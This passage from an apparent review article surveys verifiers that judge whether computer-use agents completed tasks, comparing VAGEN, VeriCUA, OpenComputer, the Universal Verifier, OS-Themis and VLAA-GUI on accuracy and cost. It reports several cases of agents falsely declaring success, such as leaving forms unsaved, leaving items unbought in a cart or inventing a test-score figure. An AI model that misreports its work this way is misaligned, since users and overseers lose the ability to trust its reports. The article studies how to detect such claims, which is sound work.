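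The trained judge, which has only four billion parameters, agreed with the test program's verdict on 82.0% of OSWorld runs. It agreed on 74.1% when it couldn't probe, so about eight points came from evidence outside the recording. GPT-5.4 with example conditions in its prompt reached 81.4%, but its probes used more than twice as many tokens. On types of task that were not used in training, the small judge agreed with 77.5% of the verdicts for phone tasks and 62.8% for web tasks, and the web figure is poor for a yes-or-no question.

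Wang, Lu and colleagues also ran VAGEN's method on the untrained four-billion-parameter model, where it reached only 65.3% on their OSWorld runs. Cui and colleagues used different runs and reference verdicts, but the gap suggests that VAGEN's 92.9% depends a good deal on Claude.

Sun and Yu's VeriCUA can check effects that do not show on the screen. It inspects the app's folders and databases, writes a list of requirements, and picks a visual check or a short program for each. It also tracks what each piece of evidence can prove. If the task is to save a note, for example, the agent's statement that it did so is only a claim, and a screenshot of the note proves only what was displayed. Only a lasting record, such as the saved file, can confirm the requirement. VeriCUA declares a requirement unmet only if two separate checks contradict it, and it abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

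In one AndroidWorld example, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A model that judged the final screenshot accepted the run, as did an automatically written test program. VeriCUA rejected it because the phone's media database listed three new files.

| Test | Accuracy of a model judging the last screenshot | Accuracy of Sun and Yu's VeriCUA | Failed runs it accepted | Runs it decided |
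|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 70% |

These accuracies count an abstention as a verdict of failure. VeriCUA was right on 95.1% of the AndroidWorld runs that it did decide.

The most direct evidence about hidden state comes from removing VeriCUA's file and database checks. Restricted to the screen, it could decide only 45% of the AndroidWorld runs, and its accuracy fell to 77.0%. It wrongly accepted three runs with or without those checks. Removing them mostly left VeriCUA undecided, whereas a verifier that always has to answer would have to guess.

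The method requires privileged access. On AndroidWorld, the system has full administrator rights on an emulated phone, but an ordinary app on someone's own phone can't read another app's database. Each check took about 97 seconds and 39,000 tokens, and Sun, Yu and colleagues say the method is better suited to filtering training data than to interactive use.

### OpenComputer reads the state with fixed programs

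The verifiers described so far decide afresh in each run what to inspect. In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes the inspection programs in advance, with one set for each of 33 desktop applications. The programs use whatever channel is most reliable, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved document. The 1,000 tasks average 6.9 checks each, and an agent succeeds at a task only if it passes all of that task's checks.

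On 120 runs that people had also judged, the programs matched the human verdict 113 times and a language-model judge matched it 95 times. The judge tended to miss errors that are tiny on the screen. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the sheet looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells detects the mistake.

The first versions of the programs agreed with people 85.2% of the time. To find errors, Wei and colleagues ran 450 easy tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong in 76 of those. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76 and raised agreement with people to 94.1%. The method can't find errors that the program and the language model share, because it examines only their disagreements.

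The comparison also slightly favours programs, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that need a visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes. A file may list the arrow and both boxes without making clear how they look together, so the screen is better evidence for such tasks.

OpenComputer is also a poor test of whether an agent saves its work, and failing to save is one of the most common hidden failures. When the agent stops, the test system itself tries to save the work in applications where saving matters. An agent that edited the document correctly but did not save it can therefore pass, although a user who closed the program would have lost the changes.

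### Effects that have not arrived yet

None of these designs can check a result that doesn't exist yet. A large upload may finish ten minutes after the agent stops, and an email may bounce the next morning. A verifier that opens the folder or the outbox in the meantime will find correct but incomplete evidence. EchoPath's "pending" verdict covers this during a run, and Sun and Yu's VeriCUA can abstain at the end. Wang and Lu's training instead gives an unresolved verdict the lowest reward, so the judge does better to guess even when the outcome is still open.

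Waiting longer before the check helps with uploads but uses up the time in which the agent could still reverse a mistake. If the user has an hour to cancel an order and the shop takes two hours to confirm it, the agent cannot wait for the confirmation and still cancel. It would have to check the order's details within the hour and return later for the confirmation.

### What it would cost to look after every step

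All four systems run after the agent has stopped. The accuracy figures in the table come from different runs and reference verdicts, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Where it looks | Agreement with the reference verdict | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN, by Cui and colleagues | Recorded screens, then the live computer | 92.9% on OSWorld-Verified, corrected by people | 17.4 steps on average |
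| Wang and Lu's VeriCUA | Recorded screens, then the live apps | 82.0% on OSWorld | Up to 30 steps, or none if the screens suffice |
| Sun and Yu's VeriCUA | Screens, files and databases | 90.5% on AndroidWorld | About 97 seconds |
| OpenComputer, by Wei and colleagues | Application state, through fixed programs | 94% of 120 runs judged by people | Running the programs, after building them for each app |

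Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 28.5 steps per attempt at an OSWorld-Verified task. Running VAGEN's usual check after each step would add almost 500 steps. The check would also click away from the page the agent was using and have to navigate back. Sun and Yu's VeriCUA would add more than half an hour to a 20-step task.

Most of those 97 seconds go into writing the checks and interpreting the results. The first look at the app and reading the files and databases take less than ten seconds in total. A system could write its checks once, at the start, and repeat only the reading after each step. OpenComputer's programs exist before the run, so they would suit this even better. But both systems test the finished result, and most of their conditions would fail until the last few steps, even in a perfect run. A program could detect that the saved file hasn't changed, but not whether the agent's last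 click was a sensible step towards changing it.

A slow check makes more sense just before an action that the agent can't undo. Suppose an agent corrects a report but doesn't save the changes, then attaches the file to an email to a client. Reading the attachment before tapping Send would reveal the mistake while the agent can still save the corrections and attach the file again. The agent would make one slow check instead of 20. Sahu and Pandey propose a gate at the same point, but neither they nor the designers of these four systems have tested such a check before an irreversible action.

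## Steps that are each right and a task that is not done

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a delivery address to an online account. The agent opens the form, enters the right name, street, city and postcode, then stops without pressing Save and reports that it has finished. The address has not been added to the account, but a verifier that compares the screens before and after each action would accept all four entries, because every field holds the right text.

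The verifier judged each step correctly but missed the failure, because a step check covers only the actions an agent takes, and the mistake here was an action the agent never took. A verifier could still catch the mistake when the agent reports that it has finished, but it would have to compare the result with the whole task, which is an outcome check. VeriSafe partly includes such a check, since its specification has conditions for Done.

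*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop applications for blind users, found the same failure in Word. The command was to save a file as a PDF. The agent opened the export options and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. Requiring every form to end with Save wouldn't solve the problem, because in one *GUI-PRA* (2025) task the agent must fill in a new contact but must not save it.

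### A wrong turn and a login wall

In a second version of the address task, the agent types the street into the city field, notices the mistake, and corrects both fields before saving, so the user gets the right address despite the bad step. In a third version, the agent works correctly until the site requires a password the user never supplied.

| What happened | Steps | Task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent filled in four fields and didn't save | All right | Not done |
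| The agent used the wrong field, corrected it and saved | One wrong | Done |
| The site demanded a password the agent didn't have | All right | Not done |

The unsaved form and the missing password look identical in this table, but the agent could have pressed Save, while only the user could have supplied the password. Training that penalized both failures equally could teach an agent to avoid correct steps on any site with a login.

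### Judges of whole runs in 2025

An outcome check has to read the whole run, and early model judges did this poorly. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks. Experts labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition. None of the 12 model judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

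One of those failures closely resembles the unsaved address. The user asked for the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, and the agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then claimed success, and the judge repeated the claim.

The judges were even worse at detecting side effects. One based on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the runs that had them, but only 7% of its flags were correct. The reported rates imply that roughly 6% of all runs had side effects, so random flags would have been correct almost as often.

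The benchmarks' own programs made the opposite mistake of rejecting successful runs. Of the runs they accepted, 83.8% had succeeded, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. One program rejected a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park because it was written to accept only the name.

### How the Universal Verifier judges a run

Corby Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft released the Universal Verifier, an outcome check for web tasks, in April 2026. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, it first writes criteria from the task alone. An earlier version wrote and scored the criteria in a single model call, and tended to choose criteria that fitted the agent's behaviour.

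The earlier criteria also included requirements that were not in the task. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The earlier criteria also required ticket information and web links, so the run failed with 5 points out of 9. Without those requirements, it passed with 5 out of 6.

Criteria written from the task can reveal an omitted step. In the address example, the agent would earn no points on a criterion for saving the address, even though every action in the run was right.

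Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few that score highest for each criterion. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, it examined ten closely. The selection is meant to show the judge enough of the run, which STEVE did not do, without giving it too many screenshots at once.

The verifier then scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's written record and then with the selected screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's account. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a test score by 6.2%, but the figure in the abstract on its screen was 2.8%.

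The process score is the points earned divided by the points available. In one task, the user wanted the price of a window seat on direct flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or a statement that there were no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking the flights and 1 of 4 for the price, so its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the price criterion wouldn't have applied, and the same work would have earned 9/9.

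The process score drops only for failures that the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, skipping a required step or giving up after one attempt. A login wall, a CAPTCHA or a sold-out item does not lower the score, as long as the agent reports the obstacle. The verifier is also designed to penalise each mistake only once. In one task, an agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and it wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice, but not for looking up Timberlake's net worth correctly.

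Criteria written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so the verifier separately searches the run for lasting changes that the user didn't request. One user asked an agent to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the cart. A step check might accept that click because it worked and is normal on a shopping site.

The outcome score is pass or fail, based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that reports a login wall can therefore get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. An agent that skips a needed save also fails on outcome, but it loses process points as well.

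Rosset and colleagues scored 597 runs by GPT-5 on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, for both process and outcome. GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of the runs but on outcome in only 39.9%. Part of this gap comes from the pass mark for process, which is 0.8, so an agent can lose up to a fifth of the points and still pass.

### Agreement with people

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench from 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs. Annotators working through an outside company, Browserbase, labelled the other 106, with at least two people per run. They judged process and outcome separately.

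The table reports agreement on outcome as Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. Each cell lists the result for the in-house runs first, then the result for the outside set.

| Judge | Model | κ | Missed errors | False alarms |
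|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

In the main comparison, the Universal Verifier has a near-zero rate of missed errors, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge. Much of that difference on the in-house runs comes from the newer model, GPT-5.2. When the older judges used it, they missed far fewer errors but also rejected many more successful runs. The Universal Verifier still agreed with people better than either judge did, which suggests its design matters too.

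The 8% on the outside runs is a better estimate than the 1%, because Rosset and colleagues refined the verifier using the in-house set. Annotators judged each outside run twice, before and after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, and the table uses their later labels. Measured against the earlier labels, the verifier's κ was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators themselves, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had accepted. By those labels it missed 5% of the errors, so its low rate of missed errors doesn't depend on the annotators having read its reasoning. This is strong evidence that the verifier seldom credits a failed run, but weaker evidence that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

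The annotators may have been right to change their minds. Of the 34 outcome verdicts they changed, 31 went from success to failure, all in agreement with the verifier. One annotator had initially given credit to an agent that found a list of Brooklyn maps but never gave it to the user. The annotator wrote that such misses often came in the "last mile".

Annotators also agreed less about process than about outcome. Before they saw the verifier's reasoning, κ was 0.57 for outcome and 0.45 for process, and afterwards it was 0.53 and 0.40. Whether an agent bought the right cereal usually has a definite answer, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it searched sensibly. These process labels cover whole runs, but the same disagreement probably affects labels for single steps, which would limit how precisely anyone can measure a step verifier.

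Even the outcome labels in AgentRewardBench, the earlier benchmark, are open to dispute. One of Microsoft's experts reviewed 30 runs that its annotators had called successful and judged eight of them failures under the Universal Verifier's guidelines.

Newer models still accept too many failed runs. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 model judges on 1,019 human-labelled runs from phones, websites and desktops. On the 284 hardest runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%. The judges' most common error was accepting runs in which the agent falsely declared success. Human annotators had also disagreed about most of these 284 runs, so ordinary runs should be easier to judge.

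### OS-Themis judges selected steps

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds an outcome check out of step checks. A Selector picks the steps that matter most, called milestones, and states what each should have achieved. A Verifier judges each milestone from the screens before and after that step, as STEVE's judge does. A Reviewer looks for gaps in the list and can send it back for revision. A Judge then uses all of this to decide whether the task succeeded. The same language model can play all four roles.

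Every milestone belongs to a recorded step, so a Save that never happened has no milestone. The Reviewer has to detect that no milestone shows the app saving the address.

Li and colleagues tested OS-Themis on 1,409 runs from five benchmarks and compared its judgments with those of the benchmarks' own programs. With the open model Qwen3-VL-235B, OS-Themis judged 88.0% of the runs correctly. A simpler method that looks only at the last two screens judged 79.6% correctly with the same model.

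They also tried two other ways to determine a run's outcome from step verdicts. One removed the Selector and had the Verifier judge every step. The other removed the Judge and counted a run as successful only if every milestone passed. The counts in the table follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Method | Successful runs accepted, of 700 | Failed runs accepted, of 709 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones, then the Judge | 576 | 45 |
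| Every step, then the Judge | 622 | 158 |
| Every milestone must pass | 35 | 4 |

Checking every step more than tripled the number of failed runs accepted. Li and colleagues attribute this to evidence dilution, in which many correct but unimportant steps hide the one failure that decides the outcome. In the address example, four correct entries could outweigh the missing Save step.

Requiring every milestone to pass was too strict, because it rejected 95% of the successful runs. Agents often make a mistake and recover, as one did after entering the street in the wrong field. Some of the rejections may also be the Verifier's errors, since one false alarm is enough to fail a run.

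OS-Themis also worked as a source of training rewards. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 47.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks before training, 54.7% after training on OS-Themis's verdicts, and 51.7% after training on verdicts based on the last two screens. The lead over the two-screen verdicts is only three or four tasks. A test with 15,110 recorded runs shows more clearly that OS-Themis's verdicts are useful. Training a smaller model on the runs that OS-Themis accepted raised its success rate by 6.9 points, while training it on all the runs lowered the rate.

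OS-Themis fared less well in a later comparison by Sun, Yu and colleagues, who ran it alongside their own *VeriCUA*, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. On OSReward's full set, OS-Themis judged 80.2% of the runs correctly, slightly fewer than a judge that makes a single model call (82.2%). On the hard runs it did better than that judge, 65.7% to 57.4%, so milestones may help mainly when the evidence is difficult to read. VeriCUA scored 87.2% on the full set and 70.4% on the hard runs.

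### Stopping too early or too late

An outcome check can also help an agent decide when to stop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes premature termination, where an agent stops before meeting the task's end conditions, from termination miss, where it continues after giving its final answer. *Are We There Yet?* attributes 19.1% of partly completed attempts (410 of 2,148) to stopping too early, continuing without progress or repeating an action. In one of these, an agent created a new Excel sheet as instructed, then kept adding more.

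The agent in *VLAA-GUI* must pass two checks before it can stop. It compares the screen with a list of success criteria, and then a separate model call reviews its claim of success against the original instruction. In one task, the agent had to make a presentation's slide numbers red. The reviewer rejected the first claim because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved, and the second because the file was still unsaved. It accepted the third after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

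With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this check reduced false claims of completion from 105 to 91 across 361 desktop tasks and raised the success rate from 68.8% to 71.7%, but 92% of the remaining failures still ended with a false claim. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 steps, the check lowered the success rate from 66.0% to 63.1%, but with 100 steps it raised the rate from 67.3% to 68.8%. A rejected claim sends the agent back to work, which may do more harm when few steps remain. The differences in success rate are each about five to ten tasks, so chance could also explain them.

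The benefit was larger on WindowsAgentArena, where the check raised the success rate from 51.3% to 60.4% with a limit of 50 steps. Most of the gain came from office tasks, where the success rate rose from 11.6% to 32.6%. Those tasks often depend on a saved file, so catching forgotten saves may account for part of the gain.

Sahu and Pandey's Fiverr agent sometimes carried on after placing a correct order because it treated the order as not yet placed. To prevent this, they used a completion verifier, a Claude model that takes the task and the current screen, decides whether the task is complete, and recommends the next action. When they added the verifier's advice to the agent's input, the agent correctly identified that the order had gone through.

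The agent was then trained on the verifier's judgments so that it wouldn't need the advice at every step. It was tested on 34 new screens where the right action was to stop. The untrained agent never stopped, while the trained agent stopped 97% of the time, averaged over five training runs. Rewards alone had no effect because the agent never tried stopping in the training examples, so it never earned a reward for it. Imitating the verifier's recommended action was enough to teach the agent to stop.

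An agent that always stopped would score 100% on this test, since stopping was right on every screen. The trained agent stopped too early on some unfinished tasks. The proposed gate, which requires the verifier to confirm that the task is complete, is meant to catch these early stops.

The training didn't improve results on whole Fiverr tasks, where the trained and untrained agents each completed two of five. Learning to stop couldn't have helped, because the untrained agent never continued after a successful order in these runs, and all its failures were incomplete checkouts. The same method helped on a LinkedIn task, where the trained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the untrained one in none of 15, but the missing action there was typing a note rather than stopping.

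### What a final check can still change

If the check runs when the agent first reports that it has finished, the agent can still go back and press Save or take the coolant sensor out of the cart. If it has already bought the sensor, the check might find the purchase too late to cancel it. An agent that chose the wrong product at step three may also waste another 20 steps on it before the final check, and a failed outcome doesn't by itself show that step three was the cause.

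The recorded screens may not show whether the task was done either. An address form can look the same whether or not the site has stored the address, and the Universal Verifier checks only the recording. VLAA-GUI's reviewer requires visible confirmation, which helps only if the app displays it. Verifiers that inspect the device after the run can look for the stored address itself. Sun and Yu's *VeriCUA* has access to files and databases. In tests on a phone and two desktop environments, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion and accepted the rest. A model judging screenshots rejected a smaller share in all three.
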